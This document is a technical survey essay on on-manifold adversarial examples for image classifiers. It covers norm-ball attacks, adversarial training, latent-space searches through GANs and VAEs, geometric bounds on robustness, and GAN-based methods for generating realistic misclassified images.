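# On-manifold adversarial examples: searching for a classifier's worst errors inside a learned model of the data

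## Realistic worst cases and the models that supply them

An adversarial example is an input chosen so that a machine learning model gets it wrong even though its correct label is clear. The best-known ones are photographs with a faint, computed pattern of noise that changes the model's answer but that people don't notice. On-manifold adversarial examples are inputs without such noise that could occur in ordinary use, such as slightly different handwriting or a face in another light, but that the model still gets wrong. Researchers look for them by searching a generative model, which has learned from a dataset to produce new items like those in it.

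Such a search is meant to return realistic inputs, but it can only return inputs that the generative model can produce. Two questions recur in the research. The first is how many errors the search misses because of this limit. The second is whether robustness on realistic inputs differs at all from good generalization, meaning accuracy on new data of the same kind as the training data.

### Adversarial examples and norm balls

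Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image that a network classified correctly and looked for the smallest change, measured by Euclidean length, that would make the network give a wrong label of their choosing. They always found one, and it was always hard to see. On MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, they also tried random noise so heavy that people could hardly read the digits. The network still classified about half of those images correctly. It got none right under the adversarial changes, even though these were more than ten times fainter, so the direction of a change matters far more than its size.

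Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed adversarial examples to the linear behaviour of neural networks, and a linear classifier in two dimensions is enough to show the effect. Suppose inputs are points $(x_1, x_2)$, all real data lie on the line $x_2 = 0$ with $x_1$ between −1 and 1, and the true label is the sign of $x_1$. The classifier $\text{sign}(x_1 + 10x_2)$ is perfect on real data because $x_2$ is always zero there, so accuracy on real data gives no reason to avoid the weight of 10. The point (1, 0) is as far from the other class as a real input can be, yet moving it down off the line by just over 0.1 makes the score negative and flips the predicted label.

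A pixel-space attack automates the search for such a step. It looks for the change $\delta$ that makes the model's loss $L$ (the penalty for a wrong or hesitant answer) as large as possible, subject to a bound on the size of the change:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(f(x+\delta), y)$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $y$ is the true label, and $\|\cdot\|$ is a norm, a measure of size. The $\ell_\infty$ norm measures the largest change to any single pixel, $\ell_2$ measures the Euclidean length of the change, and $\ell_0$ counts the pixels changed. The inputs within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$ form a norm ball. The simplest attack takes one step, changing each coordinate by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. Starting from (1, 0), this lowers both coordinates, so the score becomes $1 - 11\varepsilon$ and the classifier errs once $\varepsilon$ exceeds 1/11. Projected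 gradient descent, the standard stronger attack, takes many smaller steps and moves the point back into the ball whenever a step leaves it.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula, which they traced back to the statistician Abraham Wald and the field of robust optimization:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\; \max_{x' \in \mathcal{S}(x)} L(f_\theta(x'), y)$$

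Here $f_\theta$ is the classifier with parameters $\theta$, and $\mathcal{S}(x)$ is the set of inputs that the attacker may substitute for $x$, for instance the norm ball around it. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is training, which looks for parameters $\theta$ that keep the average worst-case loss over the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$ low. In practice this is done by adversarial training, in which each step runs the attack on a batch of inputs and then updates the model on the results. In the two-dimensional example, it would shrink the weight on $x_2$ towards zero, since that weight doesn't help on real data and lets an attack worsen the score by up to $10\varepsilon$. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues used the method to reach 89% accuracy under their strongest attacks on MNIST, and 46% on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Progress since then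 has been slow. *Position* (2025), a critique of the field, counts robustness to small perturbations among the "toy" problems that remain unsolved.

In the formula, $\mathcal{S}(x)$ need not be a norm ball. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, define it loosely as the inputs one regards as equivalent to $x$. Researchers in robust optimization call this the uncertainty set, but "search set" is plainer. The guarantee that training aims at covers only inputs in the search set, so the choice of set matters a great deal.

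### What a norm ball leaves out and lets in

Shifting a photograph by one pixel is hardly noticeable, yet for most images it is a large change in any of these norms. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) used this example in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* to argue that the norm ball fits no practical threat. They looked for a real system whose attacker would need to make imperceptible changes and found no compelling one. For example, someone who streams a boxing match illegally can crop the picture, and someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it. In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) imagined an attacker who makes a new stop sign with a different font and size. People would easily recognize it as a stop sign, but it lies far outside any small norm ball around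 the original.

The norm ball also includes too much. Most of it is unstructured noise that no camera would record, and the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that people can plainly see some of that noise on smooth, even surfaces. Changing the radius does not help. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) shows two changes to a photograph of a tennis ball. The first is nearly invisible and has $\ell_2$ length 24.3, while the second removes the tennis ball and has length 23.2. Any norm ball large enough to include the first change therefore also includes the second.

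In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) turned this into an attack on a certified defence. The defence was an MNIST classifier mathematically guaranteed, for 87% of test images, to keep the correct answer under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1). They changed images within that limit so that human labellers saw a different digit. The classifier's answer matched the human label on 60% of the images from an automated method and on 12% of those made by hand. A limit of 0.4 is very large, and at the time MNIST was the only image task on which models had become robust to changes of any substantial size, so the numbers do not apply to photographs, but the reasoning does. In the two-dimensional example, a ball of radius 0.1 around (0.05, 0) contains (−0.04, 0), a real input of the other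 class, so a classifier that gives the same answer across the whole ball must be wrong somewhere in it.

Researchers are also unlikely to find a better norm. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance that always places inputs with the same label closer together than inputs with different labels is as hard as building a perfect classifier.

One response was to stop requiring adversarial examples to lie within a small ball around a real image. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018) proposed a contest in which a defender's model must tell birds from bicycles and loses if it makes a single confident error on any unambiguous image of either. An unrestricted adversarial example is any input that people label clearly and the model mislabels. This is arguably the right set, but the definition gives no procedure for searching it, so people have to think of the images themselves.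 A generative model offers a way to automate the search.

### The data manifold and the models that imitate it

*Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues, 2024) starts from the observations that random pixel values practically never produce a natural photograph, but slightly deforming a natural photograph usually produces another one. The manifold hypothesis holds that real data lie on or near a data manifold, a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than an image has pixels. In the two-dimensional example, the manifold is the line $x_2 = 0$.

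Real image collections also have something like $x_2$. In EMNIST, a larger relative of MNIST that includes letters, certain background pixels have the same value in every image, so an attack that changes them moves off the data manifold. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, measured how far such attacks move from the manifold. On synthetic letters, where they knew the manifold exactly, the nearest manifold point to an ordinary adversarial example was almost always the original image, which means the attack had left the manifold at nearly a right angle, as the step from (1, 0) does.

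Images are only assumed to lie on a manifold. In support of this assumption, Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues cite studies that all estimate the intrinsic dimension of image collections to be orders of magnitude below the number of pixels. But Schulte and Rügamer (2026), who describe the hypothesis as still debated, show in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that the common estimators underestimate the true dimension by more as it grows. They focus on the layers inside neural networks, but work on images uses the same estimators, so it seems safest to read the published figures as lower bounds. Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, also found evidence that image data seem to lie on several disconnected pieces with different dimensions. A generator that applies a continuous function to one connected region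 of codes has a connected output, so it cannot cover two separate pieces without also producing something in the gap between them.

Nobody can write down the manifold of photographs, so researchers learn an approximation of it. A generator $G$ turns a latent code $z$, typically a short vector, into an input such as an image. Its range is the set of all inputs it can produce from the allowed codes.

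A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of two networks trained together. The encoder maps an input to a small cloud of latent codes around a central one, and the decoder learns to rebuild the input from a code in that cloud. Training penalises inaccurate rebuilding and clouds that stray from a standard bell-shaped distribution, so that afterwards a random code from that distribution should decode to something like the data. The decoder serves as the generator, and the encoder directly supplies a code for any real input.

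The "adversarial" in generative adversarial network (GAN) refers to a contest between two networks, not to adversarial examples. The generator turns random codes into images, the discriminator learns to tell those images from real ones, and the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. The basic design has no encoder, so finding the code for a given photograph requires a separate search. A generator can also produce images that pass as real while leaving out some kinds of input, a failure called mode dropping.

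A diffusion model trains on real images mixed with varying amounts of random noise and learns to estimate the noise so that it can be removed. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps. If no fresh randomness is added along the way, the starting noise determines the result and acts as a latent code with as many numbers as the image. Many systems run this process on a compressed version of the image and use a VAE's decoder to expand the result, which gives an attacker two places to search. *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (2025) varies the starting noise, whereas *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) varies the compressed image and skips most of the denoising. According to Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues, diffusion models and some GANs produce better samples than VAEs largely because they can learn a low-dimensional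 manifold, which plain VAEs struggle to do.

### Searching the codes

With a generator in hand, the search set can take two forms. The first is simply everything that the generator can draw:

$$\mathcal{S} = \{\,G(z) : z \in Z\,\}$$

where $Z$ is the set of allowed codes. Song and colleagues use a version in which the generator also takes the intended label $y$, so that the search looks for codes with $f(G(z,y)) \neq y$. If the generator were ideal, they note, this would list every unrestricted adversarial example there is. The second form stays near a known input $x$ with code $z$:

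$$\mathcal{S}(x) = \{\,G(z+\zeta) : \|\zeta\| \le \eta\,\}$$

Stutz and colleagues maximise the loss over this set as a pixel-space attack does over a norm ball, but they apply the change $\zeta$ to the code. An input found this way is an on-manifold adversarial example if it lies on the data manifold and keeps its true label. Using either set in the min-max formula gives latent-space adversarial training.

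Searching the full range tests whether a classifier has any realistic errors, while searching the local set gives a failure rate over test inputs. The local set is centred on $G(z)$, the generator's reconstruction of $x$, which may already differ from $x$. Its radius $\eta$ is meaningful only relative to a given generator, since a generator that spreads the same codes twice as far apart covers twice the distance with the same $\eta$. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) objects that both searches can vary an image in at most as many independent ways as the code has numbers. Its method adds the difference between two generated images to the real one, which doubles that limit and keeps the original's detail, but the result may fall outside the generator's range.

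In the line example, a perfect generator is $G(z) = (z, 0)$ with $z$ between −1 and 1. A search over its outputs, each with its true label, correctly finds no errors by the classifier $\text{sign}(x_1 + 10x_2)$, but a pixel-space attack with an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.1 succeeds on every real input. Latent-space training would also leave the weight of 10 unchanged, because every input in the search set has $x_2 = 0$.

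Shifting the classifier slightly, to $\text{sign}(x_1 - 0.2 + 10x_2)$, makes it err on the line itself, for $x_1$ between 0 and 0.2. The full search finds such a point, for example (0.1, 0). The local search with $\eta = 0.15$ finds one when it starts from (0.3, 0) but not when it starts from (1, 0). If the data are spread evenly along the line, an ordinary test set would expose the same fault, because the classifier would get about one input in ten wrong. One might therefore suspect that on-manifold robustness is the same thing as generalization.

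All of this assumed a perfect generator. If the generator misses real inputs that the classifier gets wrong, the search gives false reassurance. Suppose the generator for the positive class only uses codes from 0.25 upwards. It never produces inputs with codes between 0 and 0.2, so the search finds no errors, and a classifier that is wrong on a fifth of all positive inputs looks flawless.

Suppose instead that the positive generator also produces (−0.1, 0), which is actually a negative. The classifier correctly labels it "negative", but the search counts this as an error because the point came from the positive generator. Such mislabeled points waste a tester's time and, worse, in adversarial training they teach the model to call real negatives positive. They are hard to rule out, for a reason close to the one that Tramèr and colleagues gave for distances. A generator whose outputs for each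 class matched that class exactly would amount to a perfect classifier, since one could label any real input by checking which class could produce it.

A learned set can also contain unreal inputs whose labels are correct. If the generator's outputs fall slightly below the line, at $(z, -0.05)$, the first classifier, which is perfect on all real data, computes $x_1 - 0.5$ and gets half of the positive outputs wrong. A generator error of only 0.05 has this effect because the classifier is so sensitive in that direction. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues explain that such errors can happen even when an autoencoder reconstructs all its data perfectly, because the decoder was never trained on codes that the encoder does not use and may map them anywhere. Stutz and colleagues found some misshapen letters among their own results and attributed them to the learned generator.

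Whether the learned set is too small or too large decides what a result is worth. If $\hat{\mathcal{S}}$ is the learned set and $\mathcal{S}$ the true one, and $\hat{\mathcal{S}}$ contains only real inputs with correct labels, then

$$\max_{x' \in \hat{\mathcal{S}}} L(f(x'), y) \;\le\; \max_{x' \in \mathcal{S}} L(f(x'), y)$$

If the generator produces only realistic inputs with correct labels, every error the search finds is genuine, and the true worst case is at least as bad as the one measured. If some inputs are unrealistic or their true labels have changed, the measured figure may be too high or too low. People can remove many of these inputs by inspecting what the search returns, but this doesn't reveal realistic inputs that the generator can't produce. To find those, researchers have to start from real examples and measure how closely the generator can reproduce each one, as Wong and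 Kolter do in their method.

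## Two concentric spheres: errors on a manifold known exactly

Researchers can avoid the faults of a learned generator by defining the manifold themselves. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) does this with two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions. Each input is a point on one of the spheres, and the classifier has to tell whether it lies on the inner one, of radius 1, or the outer one, of radius 1.3. To draw a point, one takes a vector of 500 independent Gaussian numbers and rescales it to the chosen radius. A classifier can solve the task perfectly by comparing the input's length with 1.15.

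### No errors in 20 million tests

The attack is projected gradient descent, except that after each step it rescales the point to its original length instead of moving it back into a norm ball. This keeps the point on its own sphere, so every error it finds is an on-manifold adversarial example. A search through a learned generator cannot guarantee this.

Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points and tested it on 10 million new points from each sphere. It got all of them right. The attack still found errors, and on the inner sphere they lay at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting points. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. (Measured against the gap of 0.3 between the two spheres, 0.18 looks less tiny.)

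Two-dimensional slices through the spheres' centre show how testing missed these errors. Each slice cuts the spheres in two circles. On a random slice, the network's decision boundary ran almost midway between the circles, but on a slice through two of the worst errors, the network misclassified the entire outer circle. Such slices are so rare in 500 dimensions that random sampling practically never lands near one. The effect also seems to need many dimensions, because the attack found no errors in the networks trained below 100 dimensions, though it may have missed some.

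A simpler network makes the fault easier to see. It squares the values of its hidden units and adds them up, and after a rotation of the input its rule is to answer "outer" whenever

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500} \alpha_i z_i^2 > 1$$

where the $z_i$ are the rotated coordinates and the $\alpha_i$ are learned. The rule is right everywhere if each $\alpha_i$ lies between $1/1.3^2 \approx 0.59$ and 1. If some $\alpha_i$ is above 1, the inner point that lies exactly on axis $i$ has a sum of $\alpha_i$, and the network calls it "outer". With unlimited training data the network learned a perfect rule. With one million training points it again made no errors in 20 million tests, yet more than half of its coefficients were outside the allowed range. A random point spreads its length over all 500 coordinates, so its sum averages the coefficients, and those that are too high cancel those that are too low. Only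 a point that lines up with the bad axes exposes them.

More training does not reliably fix this. Gilmer and colleagues also started the network from a perfect rule and kept training it. The average loss kept falling, but after 1,000 steps the attack could find errors again.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* builds a similar fault by hand, with a classifier that computes the input's length from only 490 of the 500 coordinates. It scores nearly 100% on test data. Ignoring coordinates never increases the computed length, so an attack that stays on the inner sphere never succeeds, and someone who searched only there would conclude that the classifier had no faults. An attack on the outer sphere can always succeed by turning the point towards the ten ignored directions until its computed length is short enough. An attacker can also push an inner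 point along those directions until it reaches the outer sphere, which changes its true label, but the classifier will still label it "inner".

### Why a small error region is close to most points

Gilmer and colleagues proved that any classifier with a small, fixed error rate on the inner sphere has errors close to most points. Let $\mu$ be the fraction of the sphere that the classifier gets wrong and $n$ the number of dimensions. The average distance from a random point to the nearest error is then at most about

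$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.99) = 2.33$, because 99% of a bell curve lies below the point 2.33 standard deviations above its mean.

The argument starts from the fact that almost all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies in a thin band around the equator, whichever direction we call "up". The squares of a point's $n$ coordinates add up to 1, so on average each square is $1/n$, and the height of a random point is typically around $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.045 in 500 dimensions. Heights follow a bell curve with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{n}$.

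Now suppose all the errors form a cap around the north pole, as far from most of the sphere as possible. A cap that covers 1% of the surface begins 2.33 standard deviations above the equator, at a height of $2.33/\sqrt{500} \approx 0.10$. Half of all points are on or above the equator, so they are within about 0.10 of an error.

The last step uses an isoperimetric inequality, which is related to the fact that a circle has the shortest boundary of all flat shapes with a given area. Of all shapes with a given area on a sphere, a cap grows the least when all points within a given distance are added to it. If the errors are scattered in patches or form any other shape, more points lie near them. A cap is therefore the best case for the classifier, but the errors are still close even then.

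To compare actual networks with this limit, Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 of them, in three designs ranging from the squaring network to one with eight layers and 29 million parameters. While error rates were still high enough to measure, the distances were always close to the limit. The first network's distance of 0.18 is somewhat below the limit, which would be about 0.23 for an error rate of one in 10 million.

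On this dataset, the only way to move the errors much further away is to make fewer of them, which resembles the later claim by Stutz and colleagues that on-manifold robustness is generalization. But this limit applies only to classifiers that make some errors. Głuch and Urbanke (2019), in *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one*, observe that classifying each point by whether its length is above or below 1.15 produces no errors, even if an attacker may move each point by up to 0.15 in any direction.

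The limit also depends on the sphere's shape, which extends equally in all 500 directions, whereas MNIST images vary mostly along a few. Gilmer and colleagues tested the effect of this difference by cutting off the 1% of images that lie furthest along the direction of greatest variation. If a classifier's errors were exactly the inputs beyond that cut, they would be 6.59 away from an average image. An ordinary network they trained had a similar error rate, 0.7%, but its errors were 1.3 away. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues had an estimated error rate of 1.4% and an estimated distance of 5.0. So on MNIST the geometry allows much more robustness than the ordinary network had at the same test error, and adversarial training had already achieved much of that gain.

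### From spheres to smooth generators

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extends the argument to any data that a smooth generator $G$ makes from Gaussian codes, which are vectors of $d$ independent standard normal numbers. Many GANs and VAEs use such codes.

For Gaussian codes the best-case shape is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat cut. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality states that if a set of codes has probability $\Phi(a)$, then the codes within distance $\eta$ of it have probability at least $\Phi(a+\eta)$. Take as the set all codes whose images the classifier gets wrong, and let $\mu$ be its probability. Then $a = \Phi^{-1}(\mu)$, which equals $-\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$. The enlarged set covers half of all codes once $a + \eta = 0$, that is, once

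$$\eta = \Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$$

Half of all codes lie within 2.33 of an error when the error rate is 1%, and within 4.75 when it is one in a million. Cutting the error rate 10,000-fold therefore only about doubles this distance, and doubling it again, to 9.5, would require an error rate of roughly one in $10^{21}$.

These distances do not depend on $d$, but a typical code has length $\sqrt{d}$, so the same distance is a smaller relative change when $d$ is larger. If codes have 100 numbers, 2.33 is almost a quarter of the typical length, which few people would call a small change. If they have 10,000 numbers, it is 2.3% of the typical length.

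To get from codes to images, one needs the generator's Lipschitz constant $L$, the largest factor by which it stretches distances:

$$\|G(z) - G(z')\| \le L\,\|z - z'\|$$

Half of all generated images then lie within $L\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$ of an error that is itself a generated image. The sphere is almost a special case. Its generator divides a Gaussian vector by its length, about $\sqrt{500}$, so $L$ is about 0.045 and the formula gives the same 0.10 as before.

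On the sphere, the nearby error has the same true label as the starting point, but with a general generator, the error nearest to a picture of a cat may be a picture of a dog that the classifier mislabels.

The main theorem of Fawzi and colleagues concerns a related distance, from an image to the nearest generated image that the classifier labels differently. With two equally common classes, at least half of all codes lie within 0.67 of a code whose image gets the other label. This is true even of a perfect classifier, whose answer changes because the picture shows something else. If $L$ is small and codes are long, the theorem implies that pictures of different classes are barely distinguishable, for people as well as for machines. Fawzi and colleagues accept that if human vision is robust to small changes, then no smooth generator with high-dimensional codes can describe natural images.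 For photographs, I think the theorem is more plausibly read as evidence against its own assumption that such a generator exists.

They also compared the limit with practice, using GANs with 100-number codes. On CIFAR10, the theory guarantees that for a quarter of images, a change of at most 10% of the typical image's norm can alter the classifier's answer. For the classifiers they tested, the on-manifold figure was between 0.5% and 0.8%. Pixel-space attacks needed 0.02% against a standard network and 0.2% against an adversarially trained one. The classifiers were far more fragile than the geometry requires. Measured between codes, the limit was only about four to six times the observed distance, so much of the gap came from converting code distances to image distances with a cautious estimate of the generator's smoothness.

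If a generator is imperfect and its images differ from the real ones by an average distance of $\delta$ under the best possible matching, the limit on the average pixel-space distance to a changed answer grows by only $\delta$. Any classifier can also be rebuilt so that its pixel-space robustness is at least half its on-manifold robustness. The rebuilt classifier finds the generated image nearest to its input and classifies that image instead.

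### How much room the limit leaves

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*, object that this theory needs examples of different classes to be close together in code space, and they doubt that real images meet this condition. They gave each class its own generator and applied the inequality inside each class, which also keeps the true label fixed. If a classifier gets a fraction $\alpha$ of every class wrong, the share of images with an error within distance $\varepsilon$ is at least

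$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha) + \frac{\varepsilon}{L}\right)$$

minus a small allowance for codes around which the generator stretches distances by more than $L$. With $\alpha = 5\%$ and $\varepsilon/L = 1$, this comes to about 26%, so no such classifier could be right and safe from attack on more than about three quarters of images. Zhang and colleagues call the best achievable figure intrinsic robustness.

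They estimated $L$ by drawing 1,000 random codes, comparing each with 2,000 neighbours, and recording the largest ratio of image distance to code distance. For BigGAN, a large GAN that makes photographs of a requested class, the estimate was 12.4 for tabby cats and 14.5 for jeeps. On handwritten digits, it was 27 for a single GAN covering all classes, compared with 7.9 for a generator producing only zeros. With $L = 27$, the earlier theory of Fawzi and colleagues excludes nothing at any $\varepsilon$ below 3.

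Zhang and colleagues then trained classifiers on BigGAN images of ten classes, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, and attacked them in pixel space. The better of two adversarial training methods gave these results:

| Allowed change ($\ell_2$) | Accuracy under attack | Theoretical limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.5% | 83.5% |
| 2 | 49.1% | 81.8% |
| 3 | 27.8% | 80.0% |

The limit hardly changes because $L$ is so large. With $L$ near 15, an image distance of 2 guarantees only that the code distance is at least 0.13, and expanding an error region of 15% by 0.13 brings it to about 18%. On the sphere, a step of 0.10 corresponds to 2.33 in code space. Whether the inequality gives a useful limit therefore depends almost entirely on how much the generator stretches distances.

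Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are not inevitable for real image distributions, as had been claimed. Their numbers support only the narrower claim that this argument fails to prove inevitability for these images, because a high upper limit doesn't show that any classifier can come close to it. Sampling also tends to underestimate $L$, and a larger $L$ would raise the limit further, making it even less informative.

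Zhang and colleagues tried to estimate intrinsic robustness from below by searching the codes for errors within $\varepsilon$ of a given image. Robustness to this on-manifold search was much higher than to pixel-space attacks, and on the BigGAN images it came fairly close to the limit. Intrinsic robustness must be at least as high as on-manifold robustness, because one can define a hypothetical classifier that makes the same mistakes on generated images and is right everywhere else. But nobody knows how to train that classifier. The search is also difficult, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, and every error it misses inflates the estimate.

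The training and test images in these experiments all came from generators. If BigGAN leaves out some kinds of jeep, neither the limit nor the measured robustness accounts for them. Each side therefore relies on an assumption that nobody has verified for photographs. The impossibility argument requires data that spread over many dimensions without much stretching, and the estimates of Zhang and colleagues require a generator that reproduces each class faithfully.

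### The regions that networks assign to a class

These arguments start from the shape of the data. In the March preprint *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) instead studied the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. To sample from this set, they started with an image of pure noise and changed it step by step until the network was confident that it showed, say, a cat.

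They then estimated how many dimensions the samples fill. One measure, the participation ratio, uses the variances $\lambda_j$ of the samples along their principal directions:

$$\frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

If the samples vary equally in $k$ directions and not at all in the others, this ratio equals $k$. For a standard network on CIFAR10, whose images have 3,072 numbers, the ratio was about 3,060. For the real photographs in a class it was about 10, and a second method, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave about 20. On ImageNet, the network's regions filled more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions, compared with about 20 for photographs. Salvatore and colleagues call this mismatch between networks and people exponential misalignment, because volume usually grows exponentially with dimension.

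A region with that many dimensions comes close to every point. In a simplified model, where the region is a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid in $D$-dimensional space, the expected squared distance from a random point to the region contains the term $(D-d)/6$, so each added dimension brings the region closer. For images of CIFAR10's size, two random points have an expected squared distance of 512, while the squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid falls from about 500 to about 50 as $d$ rises from a few to $D$.

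Across 18 networks, those with higher accuracy under attack had regions that were lower in dimension and further from random points. Even the most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250. In a few of their lowest-dimensional classes, the samples that began as noise became recognizable horses, dogs or deer.

Strictly speaking, if a network's confidence varies continuously, every region where it exceeds 90% has the full 3,072 dimensions, because it also exceeds 90% at all sufficiently similar images. The participation ratio measures how widely the samples spread, which depends on how Salvatore and colleagues drew them. They began with noise that varies equally in all directions. If a tiny change is enough to make the network confident, the sample is still mostly that noise, and the ratio will be close to 3,072. Some of the correlation between dimension and distance may therefore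 come from the sampling method. The distances are more reliable, and they followed the same pattern across networks when the search started from real images.

Salvatore and colleagues distinguish their explanation from those of Gilmer and Fawzi on the grounds that training can shrink a network's regions but cannot change the dimension of the data. If natural images have only about 20 dimensions per class, the isoperimetric argument is also much weaker on the data manifold. On a sphere with 20 dimensions, a cap of errors that covers 1% of the surface can be about 0.5 away from a typical point, five times as far as on a sphere with 500 dimensions. The estimate of 20 may well be too low, given the bias that Schulte and Rügamer found in such estimators. If it is roughly right, most of the errors close to ordinary photographs lie off the manifold, in directions like $x_2$ in the two-dimensional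 example.

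## Adversarial images made from scratch with a GAN

A classifier with many errors off the manifold can also have errors on it. In 2017 and 2018, two groups used GANs to search for on-manifold errors on real datasets, where the exact manifold is unknown. One group searched around the latent code of a real image. The other generated images from scratch, so it needed people to label them.

### Sampling around an image's code

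Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, wanted to find errors that a classifier might make in ordinary use. They trained a GAN on unlabeled data and then added a third network, the inverter $I$, which turns an image $x$ into a code $I(x)$. They trained it so that the generator could rebuild $x$ from $I(x)$, and so that the inverter could recover a random code $z$ from the image $G(z)$. The search then looks for the nearest code whose image changes the classifier's answer:

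$$z^* = \arg\min_{\tilde z}\, \|\tilde z - I(x)\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(G(\tilde z)) \neq f(x)$$

For images, the search draws 5,000 random codes very close to $I(x)$, generates an image from each, and runs the classifier on the results. If none of the images changes the classifier's answer, the search widens the range by 0.01 and draws again. Once some do, it keeps the code closest to $I(x)$ among those that changed the answer. A faster version starts with a wide range and narrows it.

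Neither version needs gradients, so the target can be any system that returns an answer. Zhao and colleagues attacked a random forest (a vote among decision trees) and Google Translate as it was in October 2017. For Google Translate, they looked for English sentences with two verbs whose German translation had only one. In one example, the translation of "People sitting in a living room eating" left out "eating".

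Zhao and colleagues proposed the distance from $I(x)$ to $z^*$ as a measure of robustness. On MNIST it averaged 1.24 for a random forest with 90.5% test accuracy and 1.61 for LeNet, a small neural network with 98.7%. Across 80 classifiers the distance rose with accuracy, so they suggested that one could compare classifiers this way without labelled data.

But the formula only requires the classifier's answer to change, and this can also happen because the new image shows something else, as in the theorem of Fawzi and colleagues. The search has to go further when the classifier is more accurate, which makes a change in the true class more likely. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they assume small changes keep the class, and that they saw exceptions.

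Their small pilot study with human judges fits this explanation. People thought 88% of the images that fooled the random forest looked handwritten, compared with 71% for LeNet. Similarly, they found 81% of the altered sentences similar to the original when the target language classifier had 69.6% accuracy, but only 58% when it had 89.0%. In photographs of churches and towers, the search sometimes turned a tree into a tower, and it isn't obvious that "tower" is then the wrong answer.

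### Choosing what people see and what the classifier answers

Song and colleagues define their target with an oracle $o$, a function that gives the true label of every image in a set $\mathcal{O}$. This set contains all images that look realistic to people, and in practice the oracle is human judgement. The unrestricted adversarial examples for a classifier $f$ are then

$$\mathcal{A}_u = \{\,x \in \mathcal{O} : o(x) \neq f(x)\,\}$$

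This category includes adversarial examples near a test image, as long as they still look realistic, and the ordinary mistakes a classifier makes on a test set.

The generator $g(z, y)$ takes a code $z$ and the intended label $y$. It is part of an auxiliary classifier GAN (AC-GAN), in which a second classifier, $c$, learns to recognize the classes of real and generated images. The generator's training loss is lower when $c$ recognizes the label the generator was given.

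The attacker chooses a class $y_s$ that people should see and a class $y_t$ that the target classifier should answer. The attack draws a random code $z^0$ and then changes the code by gradient descent to reduce a sum of three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_0 + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_1 + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_2$$

The first term is small when the target classifier gives the wrong answer with high confidence:

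$$\mathcal{L}_0 = -\log f(y_t \mid g(z, y_s))$$

The second term keeps the code near its random starting point:

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max\{|z_i - z_i^0| - \epsilon,\; 0\}$$

Each of the code's $m$ numbers can move by up to $\epsilon$ without penalty, and any further movement adds to the loss. With $\lambda_1 = 100$, moving every number 0.01 beyond $\epsilon$ raises the loss as much as dividing the classifier's probability for $y_t$ by about 2.7. Without this penalty, every search for a given class might end at the same image. The penalty keeps each run near a different random code, so the results vary.

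The third term is small when the auxiliary classifier still sees the intended class:

$$\mathcal{L}_2 = -\log c(y_s \mid g(z, y_s))$$

The check by $c$ is meant to prevent label changes. An image that fools both $c$ and $f$ would pass it whatever the image showed, so Song and colleagues hoped the two would make different mistakes.

If a run ends without fooling the target classifier, the attack draws a new starting code and tries again. The results therefore cover only images that have already fooled the classifier.

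### Adding pixel noise

A generator cannot draw every detail of a real image, so Song and colleagues also tried a version that adds a little adjustable noise to the output:

$$g(z, y) + \epsilon_{\text{attack}} \tanh(\tau)$$

Here $\tau$ has one number per pixel value, and the search adjusts it along with the code. Because $\tanh$ lies between −1 and 1, no pixel value can change by more than $\epsilon_{\text{attack}}$.

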